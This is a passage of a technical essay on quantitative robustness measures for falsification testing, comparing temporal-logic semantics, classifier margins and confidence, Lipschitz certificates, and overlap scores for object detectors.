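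Masking also happens with a single quantity, because "always" is a minimum over time. In *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example*, Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) simulated a car with adaptive cruise control following another car for 30 seconds. They varied how hard the lead car accelerated and then braked, with 20 settings for each, giving 400 runs. The following car always had to keep the distance it would need to avoid a collision if the lead car braked. When the lead car accelerated hard and hardly braked, the gap only grew. The smallest margin was then the one at time zero, which was the same in all these runs, so ρ was the same too. A search that starts among these runs therefore can't use differences in ρ to choose a direction.

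### Rescaling, smoothing and adding

The obvious remedy for the scale problem is to normalise each predicate by dividing it by a typical size for its quantity. Dividing by a positive number preserves the sign, so the verdict never changes. But the choice of sizes can change which predicate determines ρ. If 20 metres counts as one unit of distance and 0.4 as one unit of confidence, the two lowest values become 0.025 and 0.05, and ρ comes from the distance. If 5 metres counts as one unit of distance instead, they become 0.1 and 0.05, and ρ comes from the confidence. The guarantee about nearby runs still holds, but the tester has to multiply ρ by each scale to get the allowed change in metres or in confidence.

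I don't think any choice of scales is neutral, because the scales set how many metres matter as much as a given loss of confidence.

*Using Valued Booleans to Find Simpler Counterexamples in Random Testing* (2018) introduces a logic in which the tester defines "severity" for each problem.

Normalisation does not prevent masking, because the minimum is still the value of a single term. To make the other terms count, researchers have replaced the minimum. Ramezani and colleagues tried the average over time for satisfied runs and kept the minimum for violated ones. In the region where ρ had been constant, the average differed from run to run, and its sign matched that of the minimum in all 400 runs. However, the average does not guarantee that a run will still satisfy the requirement after any change smaller than the average margin. For the distances 12, 9, 6, 5.5 and 7 metres, the average margin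 is 2.9 metres, but reducing the 5.5 by 0.6 metres violates the requirement.

Smooth versions use a formula that approximates the minimum while depending on every term. A common one, for values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a sharpness setting $k > 0$, is

$$\mathrm{softmin}_k(a_1,\dots,a_n) = -\frac{1}{k}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k a_i}.$$

The smooth minimum of $n$ terms is never above the true minimum and at most $\ln(n)/k$ below it, so a larger $k$ guarantees a closer approximation. Leung and colleagues use smooth approximations because their method needs gradients, the rates at which the robustness value ρ changes with each part of the signal. An exact minimum has a nonzero gradient only with respect to its lowest term.

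The approximation can give the wrong verdict. With $k = 1$, the example run scores −0.12, although the car never came closer than 5.5 metres. With $k = 10$, it scores 0.499, which is nearly exact, but terms well above the minimum again have almost no influence. Long runs need a larger $k$ because the possible error grows with the number of readings. A falsifier that uses a smooth value should therefore check each supposed counterexample with the exact rules.

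Valued Booleans avoid wrong verdicts by keeping the verdict and the number apart. Each result is a pair: true or false, and a size that is never negative. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, compare two ways of computing the size. One is essentially the min/max rules. The other, the additive semantics, defines "and" as follows:

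- if both parts are true, with sizes $x$ and $y$, the result is true with size $1/(1/x + 1/y)$;
- if only one part is false, the result is false with that part's size;
- if both are false, the result is false with size $x + y$.

The sizes of two true parts combine by the formula for electrical resistors in parallel, so the smaller size dominates the result but the larger one still has some effect. "Always" combines moments the same way, with a correction for the time between readings, so the size of a lasting violation is its depth added up over time. A car that is 0.4 metres too close for three seconds has a violation of size 1.2, whereas min/max would give 0.4 however long it lasted.

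The following table shows how each method responds when the third distance in the example falls from 6 to 5.6 metres, so that the car comes close to the limit twice.

| Method | Original run | Third distance lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2.9 | 2.82 |
| Smooth minimum, $k = 1$ | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Smooth minimum, $k = 10$ | 0.499 | 0.469 |
| Additive, one-second steps | 0.257 | 0.219 |

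The minimum can miss changes that other robustness measures register, but responding to every change can also mislead. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues describe a run whose margin is mostly 3 and dips to 1, and another whose margin starts higher but later dips almost to 0. The additive semantics gives the second run the better score because its long stretch of high margin outweighs the near miss, whereas min/max semantics correctly ranks the first run higher.

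The additive size isn't a safe radius either. If two requirements fail by 0.4 and 0.3 metres, the additive size is 0.7 metres, but a shift of just over 0.4 metres could repair both. It also doesn't solve the scale problem, because metres and probabilities can't be meaningfully added or compared.

### Which laws of logic survive

In ordinary logic, a tester can rewrite a formula in any equivalent form without changing the verdict. This also holds under both semantics of valued Booleans, but the rewrite may change the size of the robustness value.

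| Law | Size under min/max | Size under additive |
|---|---|---|
| "not not p" equals "p" | Same | Same |
| "not (p and q)" equals "(not p) or (not q)" | Same | Same |
| Order and brackets don't matter in "p and q and r" | Same | Same |
| "p and true" equals "p" | Same | Same |
| "p and p" equals "p" | Same | Changes |
| "p and (q or r)" equals "(p and q) or (p and r)" | Same | Changes |
| "p or not p" equals "true" | Changes | Changes |

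The additive failures have practical consequences. If two teams both include the 5-metre rule and someone joins their lists of rules with "and", the size of the robustness value halves for a run that satisfies the rule and doubles for a run that violates it.

Min/max fails only on the last law. "True" has infinite size, since nothing could make it false, but "p or not p" gets only the size of p. This sounds like a curiosity, but it affects ordinary requirements with an if-then-else in them. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues use the rule that a car in third gear or lower must stay below 50 km/h, and otherwise below 200. There are two standard ways to write this:

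- (low gear and below 50) or (not low gear and below 200);
- (if low gear, then below 50) and (if not low gear, then below 200).

Logically equivalent formulas can have different robustness values. Suppose a car's speed must not exceed 50 km/h in low gear or 200 km/h otherwise. Let $g$ be "low gear", written as $3 - \text{gear} \ge 0$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the predicates for the lower and higher speed limits. The requirement can be written as $(g \land a) \lor (\lnot g \land b)$ or as $(\lnot g \lor a) \land (g \lor b)$. In second gear at 30 km/h, $g$, $a$ and $b$ have the values 1, 20 and 170. The first formula gives max(min(1, 20), min(−1, 170)) = 1, which is a number of gears, and the second gives min(max(−1, 20), max(1, 170)) = 20, which is in km/h.

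Lidén Eddeland and colleagues conjecture that no definition of "and" can ignore order, brackets and repetition while remaining sensitive to both parts. If "sensitive" means that any change in the size of one part changes the result, a short argument proves them right. Let $m$ be the size of "$x$ and $y$". Then "$m$ and $x$" also has size $m$, because "$x$ and $y$ and $x$" reduces to "$x$ and $y$". But "$m$ and $m$" has size $m$ too, so sensitivity requires $x = m$. The same argument gives $y = m$, so the definition could only work when the two sizes were equal. Every definition therefore lacks at least one of these properties: the minimum is not sensitive to both parts, the additive rule is affected by repetition, and an average taken two terms at a time depends on the brackets.

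### Do Boolean specifications compose better?

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* treats the choice between Boolean and quantitative specifications as an open challenge. In the 2017 version, Seshia and colleagues described a mismatch between formal methods, which mostly use true/false specifications, and machine learning, which mostly uses cost or reward functions, and they suggested moving to quantitative languages. In the 2020 version, they wrote that Boolean specifications "are easier to compose", while objective functions suit optimisation and allow finer distinctions. Seshia repeated the comparison in a 2021 talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, and added that Boolean specifications fit existing formal tools. Neither the paper nor the talk argues at any length that Boolean specifications are easier to compose, so that claim is worth checking against the rules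 above.

Quantitative specifications, like Boolean ones, can be composed in the sense that large formulas can be built from small ones. The value of a formula depends only on the values of its parts. Under min/max semantics, implications can also be chained. Suppose that on some run "if A then B" and "if B then C" both have values of at least $m > 0$. For instance, A might be "the distance estimate is accurate", B "the car brakes in time" and C "the car keeps 5 metres away". If B has a value of at least $m$, then C must as well, because otherwise the value of "if B then C" would be below $m$. If B's value is below $m$, then "not A" must have a value of at least $m$. In both cases "if A then C" has a value of at least $m$, so its value is at least the smaller of the two premises' values.

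With Boolean specifications, two teams can join their requirements with "and" without deciding how many metres should count as much as a tenth of a confidence scale, and an engineer can simplify the combined specification without changing what the monitor returns. Seshia's claim therefore holds, but the advantage lies in avoiding a common scale and in rewriting specifications safely, and it is much larger over the additive semantics than over min/max.

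(Composition can also mean proving that a whole system is safe from separate proofs about its components. Here neither kind of specification helps much yet. Seshia and colleagues write that no theory for combining such proofs exists yet for AI-based systems.)

Robustness values also do not always help optimisation. In the cruise-control example, the min-based value was constant over a whole region of the search space, where it was no more useful than a Boolean verdict.

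Seshia and colleagues propose combining Boolean and quantitative specifications. STL already does this simply, since one formula has both semantics, and a monitor can use the Boolean verdict to identify counterexamples and the robustness value to rank the other runs. They also suggest a rulebook, which arranges specifications in a hierarchy. If avoiding a collision ranks above staying in lane, a tester can compare two runs on collisions first and on lane-keeping only if they tie. The tester then doesn't have to weigh one rule against the other, though rules of equal rank still need a weighting.

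None of these methods can supply information that the predicates don't contain. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues show this with a requirement on engine speed and vehicle speed. Written as two inequalities, the requirement has many possible robustness values. If another program has already reduced both comparisons to a single 0 or 1, the formula can only test whether that signal is 0, so it has only two possible values. Their rule for an equality test assigns an arbitrary constant as the magnitude, whether the test is true or false. The label check `yTrue == yPred` is an equality test, so an STL formula built on it returns a number that conveys only whether the formula is satisfied.

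## Turning a classifier's answer into a graded value

"The label is correct" tests equality rather than an inequality over a measured quantity, so a temporal-logic formula can give it only two values, say +1 and −1. If the tester gradually darkens a picture, the value stays at +1 until the label changes, then drops to −1. An image that scores +1 may be one tiny change away from an error, so the value doesn't give the safe radius that a robustness value normally gives. Recoding the label doesn't help. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the winning class switches abruptly at a decision boundary, so the label can't vary smoothly with the input unless it is constant. A useful graded value has to come from what the network computes before it picks a label, or from the distance between the image and the nearest error.

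### The margin

A classifier's scores for the classes are called logits, and the highest one decides the label. Write the logits for image $x$ as $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and the correct class as $y$. If the monitor records the logits, the label check does become a set of inequalities: $z_y - z_j \ge 0$ for every other class $j$. Joining these with "and" and taking the minimum, as in temporal logic, gives the margin:

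$$m(x) = \min_{j \ne y}\,(z_y - z_j) = z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j.$$

Suppose the picture shows a car and the logits are 4.1 for car, 3.6 for lorry and −2.0 for cyclist. The margin $m$ is 4.1 − 3.6 = 0.5. If the lorry's logit rises to 4.5, the margin becomes −0.4 and the label is wrong. The margin is positive when the correct class has the highest logit and negative when another class does. It is zero only when the correct class ties with another for the highest logit, and the label then depends on how the program breaks ties.

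The size of $m$ also matters, because the label can't change as long as every logit changes by less than $m/2$. For example, closing a gap of 0.5 requires at least one of the two logits to move by 0.25 or more. However, the gap doesn't measure how large a change to the picture would move the logits that far.

The margin became popular through attacks on neural networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a network output a chosen wrong label $t$. Optimisation algorithms handle the condition "the label is $t$" badly, so the attack needed a function that is zero or negative exactly when the condition holds. They compared seven candidates, and the most effective was

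$$f(x) = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\ 0\big),$$

which is the margin with $t$ in place of $y$, the sign reversed and everything below zero cut off. (One of the other candidates, based on whether the probability of $t$ reaches 0.5, doesn't quite fit the definition. With three or more classes, $t$ can win with a probability of 0.4.) The final attack moves the cut-off to an adjustable $-\kappa$, so that the search keeps improving until the wrong label leads by $\kappa$.

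*DeepMetis* (2021), which generates extra test images, uses a margin to score correct answers and gives every wrong answer −1. This cut-off is enough for an attacker who only wants the label to change, but not for a tester who wants to know how bad the failures are, because a slightly wrong answer and a gross error get the same score. Using the margin for wrong answers too would separate them without extra computation.

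### Softmax confidence

Many monitors use probabilities instead of logits. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

People usually call the softmax value of the winning class the network's confidence. A tester can also compute a margin from the softmax values, $p_y - \max_{j \ne y} p_j$. *DeepHyperion* (2021), a search-based test generator, and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* both use this margin as their score. Its sign is correct because softmax never changes which class comes first.

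The difficulty is saturation. With only two classes, the values look like this:

| Logit margin | Confidence in the correct class | Softmax margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.9866 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99991 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.999999996 |

If an image has a logit margin of 20, that margin must fall by half before the confidence changes in the fourth decimal place. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so above that point the graded value, like a Boolean verdict, no longer changes with the margin.

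Two of Carlini and Wagner's seven candidate objective functions differ only in that one uses logits and the other uses softmax outputs. On handwritten digits, with a random wrong label as the target, the logit version succeeded every time, while the softmax version succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the search kept pixel values within range.

Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits about 80 times larger, so most of the softmax outputs for the losing classes rounded to 0. Attacks that relied on those outputs had no gradient to follow. Their new attack used the logit margin instead and succeeded on every image. Anyone relying on the softmax values would have mistaken the effect of rounding for near-complete robustness.

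A tester whose model returns only probabilities can often undo the damage, because the common denominator cancels:

$$\ln p_y - \ln \max_{j \ne y} p_j = m(x).$$

This works as long as the model's operator hasn't rounded the probabilities too heavily.

### Is 0.9 really 90%?

Softmax outputs do have one attraction. Logits have no natural unit, whereas a confidence of 0.9 appears to mean a 90% chance of being right. A network for which this is true is called calibrated. Researchers usually measure the departure from it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. With $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions in bin $b$, the expected calibration error is

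$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|.$$

Earlier studies found that networks are overconfident, and some still are. A ten-class image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had an average confidence of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4%. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence in newer models. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ConvNeXt network was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. So a confidence of 0.8 can correspond to quite different accuracies in two networks, and it isn't safe to assume whether it is too high or too low.

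The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a number $T$ fitted on labelled images. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) likewise reports that calibration fitted on validation data carried over to held-out test sets. Dividing the logits by $T$ also divides every margin by $T$, so it doesn't change the labels or the signs and order of the margins. Temperature scaling therefore helps a tester set a threshold in terms of probability or compare two networks, but it can't help them find failures in one network using logit margins.

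Calibration is also difficult in falsification, because the search is designed to move towards unusual scenes. Hekler and colleagues tested models on ImageNet pictures with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. For the EVA model, every recalibration method they tried made calibration worse at the two highest levels. Temperature scaling added 0.018 to the ECE at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5. The type of picture also matters. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

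Doubtful labels are also a problem for calibration. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the usual methods treat one stored label per image as the truth. For the scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, the ideal confidence is 0.5, and a network that reports it will have a margin near zero. A falsifier will tend to select such images even though the network's confidence is already ideal. The paper's method adjusts the confidence to match the spread of the annotators' answers, which requires several annotators per image.

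### Distance to the nearest error

The other approach is to measure how far the image itself is from an error. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the many versions of this idea with one specification. Starting from an input $x$, an adversary looks for an input $x^*$ that meets three constraints:

1. $x^*$ belongs to a set $\tilde X$ of admissible inputs, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.
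2. $x^*$ is close to $x$, typically $\mu(x, x^*) \le \alpha$ for some distance function $\mu$.
3. The network's behaviour changes by at least $\beta$ in the unwanted direction, or simply produces a wrong label.

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, this is a decision problem with a Boolean answer. Freeing either number turns it into an optimisation problem with a graded answer. For a correctly labelled picture in which only the brightness can change, the decision problem is whether any change of up to 0.1 makes the label wrong. Suppose the answer is "no". Minimising $\alpha$ might then show that the label first goes wrong at a change of 0.17, which is the perturbation distance. Maximising $\beta$ might show that the worst change within 0.1 lowers the margin from 3 to 1.2. The distance and the remaining margin both measure how close the label is to going wrong, in units of brightness and score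 respectively.

The perturbation distance depends on $\mu$. For pixels, researchers mostly use the number of pixels changed, the largest change to any pixel value ($L_\infty$), or the Euclidean distance ($L_2$), the square root of the summed squared changes. None of these accurately measures how different two pictures look. In the semantic feature space, the distance is between scenes. Seshia defines semantic robustness using a renderer $R$. If scenes $s$ and $s'$ are similar, the network should give similar outputs on the pictures $R(s)$ and $R(s')$. The answer can then be "the label becomes wrong if the car moves 40 centimetres to the left", although combining centimetres with changes in brightness brings back the scale problem.

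The perturbation distance gives a falsifier no measure of how wrong the network is on a mislabelled image, because every such image is already an error and so has distance 0. A signed version could assign each of these images the negative of its distance to the nearest correctly labelled one, but this needs a second search.

It also assumes that the correct answer stays the same throughout the change. This is safe for tiny changes but eventually false for larger ones, because a 4 can be altered until it really is a 9. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan draw a ball of the same radius around each of many labelled images and don't count a change of label as a fault where balls from different classes overlap.

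### Building a distance out of verdicts

Finding the exact perturbation distance takes a lot of computation, but attacks and verifiers can bound it. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.3, the true distance is at most 0.3, and if a verifier proves that there is no error within 0.1, the true distance is more than 0.1. On large networks, the gap between the two bounds may be wide.

A tester can get a distance from a verifier that returns only yes or no by running it repeatedly. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* for an Airbus prototype that classifies 32-by-32 greyscale images as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. A brightness change adds the same number $b$ to every pixel. To check such changes, they put one extra input in front of the network, connected it to every pixel with weight 1,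 and let the verifier vary only that input. A similar construction handles contrast.

If the network fails for some brightness change of up to 0.2, that failure also falls within the range of up to 0.3, so the wider range needs no separate check. Likewise, a proof that the network is robust to changes of up to 0.3 also covers changes of up to 0.2. Binary search over nine contrast settings per image needed 3,915 calls to the verifier for the 1,145 correctly classified images, about 3.4 per image instead of nine. The combined checks of noise and brightness were harder, and the verifier ran out of time on 48 images despite a limit of 80 hours per image.

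The classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, which the researchers call somewhat reassuring because outdoor lighting is so unpredictable. However, only the size of the difference is informative, because its direction was guaranteed. Noise of size 0.1 lets each pixel change independently by up to 0.1, which includes changing every pixel by the same amount, so a network that is robust to this noise is also robust to a brightness change of the same size.

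(Even an exact distance describes only the nearest error. One network may have a single bad point at distance 0.2 and another may fail on half of all inputs beyond it. Downing and Bultan (2023), in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, therefore argue for measuring the share of nearby inputs that keep the correct label. Exact counting gives firm answers but scales badly, while sampling handles large networks but can't distinguish no errors from very few.)

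### From margin to distance

The margin is cheap and the perturbation distance is meaningful, so it would be convenient to convert one into the other. What's missing is how fast the margin can change. Suppose the margin is $L$-Lipschitz near $x$, meaning that it never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input:

$$|m(x) - m(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Then $m(x') \ge m(x) - L\,\|x - x'\|$, and the right-hand side is positive whenever $\|x - x'\| < m(x)/L$. So no error lies closer than

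$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{L}.$$

This is the same division by $L$ that gives the safe radius in temporal logic, applied to images instead of runs. The bound on $L$ has to hold over the whole region that the guarantee covers. If it holds only within 0.1 of the image, a computed radius of 0.5 guarantees a radius of only 0.1.

Now compare two images:

| | Margin $m$ | Lipschitz constant $L$ nearby | No error closer than $m/L$ |
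|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Image B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Image A has the larger margin, but B's guaranteed distance is five times A's. The true distances may not follow the same order, because $m/L$ is only a lower bound and the nearest error to A might be 3 away. However, A's margin of 2 does not rule out an error at a distance of 0.2.

Brau and colleagues conclude that a large margin is no evidence of robustness without a known bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$. In their example, an ordinary ResNet-56 network had a margin of 10.2 on one small photograph, but a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

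Published certificates often contain an extra $\sqrt 2$ because they bound how fast the whole vector of logits changes, not how fast the margin changes. If $L$ is that bound in Euclidean distance, the margin can change up to $\sqrt 2$ times as fast, since one logit can fall while another rises. The guaranteed radius for $L_2$ changes to the input is therefore $m/(\sqrt 2\, L)$. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) was an early method that used such bounds to train networks for a larger guaranteed radius.

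The division also removes the arbitrary scale of the logits, since multiplying them all by a factor multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by that factor. A tester can therefore compare guaranteed distances across networks, which isn't possible with margins.

Within one network, dividing the margin by $L$ can change the ranking of images only if $L$ is local. A single constant for the whole network divides every margin by the same number, so the images stay in the same order. The result has a unit and a guarantee that the plain margin lacks, but a falsifier that only ranks images would behave the same with either. A reversal like the one between A and B requires either two networks or a separate bound for each image.

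### How far certificates reach

Finding a usable $L$ is the hard part. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers always gives a valid bound, but it is usually too large to be useful. For example, if each of twenty layers can double a change in its input, then $L = 2^{20}$, about a million, and a margin of 10 guarantees a distance of only about 0.00001. Researchers address this problem in two main ways.

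One is to build the network from layers that can't amplify a change at all, so that $L = 1$. The largest such networks are in Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, with up to two billion parameters. These are their best results on ImageNet, where an image counts as certified only if its label is both correct and provably stable:

| Certified $L_2$ distance | Accuracy on unchanged images | Correct and certified |
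|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The researchers trained a separate network for each distance. The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy, with both networks scoring far below ConvNeXt's 86.2%. Brau and colleagues add that the attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. This excludes a large share of current vision models.

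The other way is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. A program adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, runs the network on all of them and outputs the most common label. If that label has a probability $p_A$ above 1/2 under the noise, no $L_2$ change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. Brau and colleagues show that this is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, once the probabilities have been passed through $\Phi^{-1}$. The guarantee belongs to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network, and it holds only with high probability, because the program estimates $p_A$ from samples. It is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the cost of certifying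 50,000 ImageNet pictures at over 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each.

For someone testing scenes, the larger problem is that these distances are so small. In a 224 by 224 colour image, an $L_2$ distance of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step out of 255. If a car moves so that a 10 by 10 pixel patch changes by half the brightness range, the distance is 8.7. A certificate of 1 rules out a change in the classifier's answer from sensor noise of that size, but it doesn't cover the next scene a falsifier would try.

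Certifying programs can also have faults. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of one well-known certifier found errors that allowed a demonstration to certify 98.42% of a digit test set at a distance of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common way of estimating $L$ approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified distance too large.

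### Confident errors

Both the margin and the confidence come from the network whose reliability is in question. If the network misclassifies a cyclist as a lamp post with high confidence, both values will be high. This is a serious objection to graded values, but it applies only in some situations.

Where a renderer supplies the ground truth, the monitor computes the margin for the correct class, so a confident error has a strongly negative margin and stands out most in the table. The margin is less helpful while the search is still finding only correct answers. Suppose a network detects cones perfectly in front of a blue car, with a margin of 12, and fails completely in front of an orange one. The failure could be anticipated from the margin only if it fell gradually between the two colours, which depends on its rate of change across scenes. The problem is worse without ground truth, because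 the monitor can then compute only the margin for the predicted class, which is never negative.

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines the confidence reported by VGGT, a model that reconstructs three-dimensional structure from pictures. Confidence was informative overall, with the failure rate falling from 64% in the least confident quarter of image pairs to 6% in the most confident quarter. Within each quarter, though, it ranked failures above successes only 47% to 64% of the time, where 50% is chance. A probe, a small model trained to predict failures, did so 82% to 92% of the time on the same pairs. A falsifier guided by confidence would therefore find the groups of inputs where failures are common, but would have little help in finding the failures within each group.

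The objection still holds for a calibrated network, because calibration makes confidence correct only on average over a group of images. Even a perfectly calibrated network gets one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence wrong. The objection also holds for certified distances. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem using the margin of the predicted class, which can be computed without knowing the true class. A certificate therefore shows that an answer is stable, but a confidently wrong answer can also be very stable.

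The remaining option is to compute a score from something other than the network's final outputs. Attaoui and Pastore, who had no terrain labels, also tried surprise adequacy, which compares the network's internal activations on a test image with those on its training images. A network is expected to be less trustworthy on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

The evidence for such distances is mixed. In *ShiftGuard*, misclassified images lay farther from the centre of their predicted class than correctly classified ones, at 0.714 on average against 0.558. But this distance ranked errors less well than confidence did, and combining the two was worse than using confidence alone. A likely explanation, from Shin and Kim (2026) in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, is that most such distances measure how well an image's features separate the classes, which the confidence already reflects. They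 find that information is added by how typical the image is for its class in the part of the features that the main directions of variation leave out. Distance from the training data can therefore be measured in different ways, and the most obvious one may add nothing to confidence.

A second network can also serve as a reference. *DiffGAN* (2024) searches for images on which two classifiers disagree. Its score starts from the Euclidean distance between their probability vectors, which can be sizeable even when both give the same label. For example, if the classifiers give the same winning class probabilities of 0.85 and 0.55 and spread the rest evenly over three other classes, the vectors are about 0.35 apart. The score therefore also takes the labels into account. In the paper's example, an image scores 1.3 if the labels differ and 0.3 if they agree. Different labels prove that at least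 one network is wrong, but two networks trained on similar pictures may well make the same confident error.

None of these outside scores has a natural zero separating satisfaction from violation. A surprise value of 0.7 counts as a violation only once someone picks a threshold, and even then it marks the image as suspicious, not as misclassified. These scores can help a falsifier choose which scene to try next, but deciding whether a result is a counterexample still requires the ground truth.

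## Graded values for object detectors, video and vision-language models

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and the number of boxes varies from image to image. The margin can grade only the class of a single box, so it doesn't account for a box in the wrong place or a car that the detector missed.

### Overlap as a score

Intersection over union (IoU), the shared area of two boxes divided by the area they cover together, is already a number between 0 and 1, so the monitor can return it instead of only comparing it with a threshold. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, print the output of the detector SqueezeDet on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving videos. In the first frame, the detector drew two boxes around what appears to be one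 person on a bicycle (positions in pixels):

| Box | Left | Top | Right | Bottom | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 479 | 124 | 690 | 382 | 211 × 258 = 54,438 |
| Pedestrian | 522 | 130 | 632 | 377 | 110 × 247 = 27,170 |

The pedestrian box lies entirely inside the cyclist box, so the shared area is 27,170, the combined area is 54,438, and

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{27{,}170}{54{,}438} \approx 0.499.$$

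Suppose the larger box were the ground truth and the smaller one the prediction. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, the prediction fails, but if it were one pixel wider, its IoU would be 0.504 and it would pass. The graded value IoU − 0.5 would change only from −0.001 to 0.004. The threshold is a convention, and some benchmarks use other values. KITTI, for example, requires 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

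The sign of IoU − 0.5 matches the verdict, but the magnitude isn't a distance in pixels. Moving a perfect box 10 pixels sideways lowers the IoU to 0.90 if the box is 200 pixels wide and to 0.33 if it is 20 pixels wide. Two boxes with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how far they can move before the verdict changes.

### Where overlap fails as a score

If the detector misses a car, there is no predicted box and no IoU to compute. Most programs assign 0, which is also the score of every box that doesn't overlap the true one. A box 10 pixels to the side of a car and a box at the other end of the picture both get 0, so a search can't rank such results by their scores.

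With several objects, the monitor must also match predicted boxes to true boxes. A common method goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident and matches each one to the unmatched object it overlaps most. Suppose two cars overlap in the image, and their true boxes are equally tall and span 0 to 100 and 60 to 160 pixels horizontally. The detector draws one box exactly on the first car and another, more confident one, at 29 to 129. The confident box overlaps the first car slightly more, so it is matched to that car. The exact box is then matched to the second car, and the worse of the two overlaps is 0.25. If the confident box were two pixels further right, it would be matched to the second car and the exact box to the first. The worse overlap would rise to 0.55, turning a failure into a pass.

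The jump disappears if the monitor instead chooses the pairing whose smallest overlap is largest. The score then goes from 0.53 to 0.55, because a maximum over a fixed set of pairings changes gradually when the overlaps do.

Boxes that don't touch need a measure that takes account of the gap. Let $C$ be the smallest box that encloses both $\hat B$ and $B$. Generalised IoU subtracts the share of $C$ that neither box covers:

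$$\mathrm{GIoU} = \mathrm{IoU} - \frac{|C| - |\hat B \cup B|}{|C|}.$$

Distance IoU subtracts $d^2/c^2$ instead, where $d$ is the distance between the centres of the two boxes and $c$ is the diagonal of $C$. For a true box of 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size at the same height, the scores are:

| Gap between the boxes | IoU | Generalised IoU | Distance IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
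| 10 pixels | 0 | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| 300 pixels | 0 | −0.60 | −0.62 |

When one box lies inside the other, as in the bicycle example, the smallest box enclosing both is the larger box, so generalised IoU equals plain IoU wherever the inner box is. But distance IoU falls as the inner box moves off centre.

None of these measures helps when the detector returns no box. But a detector usually computes many candidate boxes and discards those whose confidence is below a cut-off, so a monitor that can read the candidates can see how nearly the detector found the car. If the best candidate overlaps a missed car with an IoU of 0.8 and has a confidence of 0.35 against a cut-off of 0.5, the requirement "some box overlaps the car by at least 0.5 and has confidence of at least 0.5" gets

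$$\min(0.8 - 0.5,\ 0.35 - 0.5) = -0.15.$$

At a confidence of 0.05 the value would be −0.45, a much clearer miss. For an invented object, the monitor takes the cut-off minus the confidence of the unmatched box. Computing these values requires access to the candidate boxes before the program filters them and removes duplicates, which a detector on somebody else's server may not offer. The method also combines overlap and confidence in one minimum. Both run from 0 to 1, so the scale problem is milder than with metres, but there is still no reason to treat 0.1 of overlap as equivalent to 0.1 of confidence.

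### Timed Quality Temporal Logic

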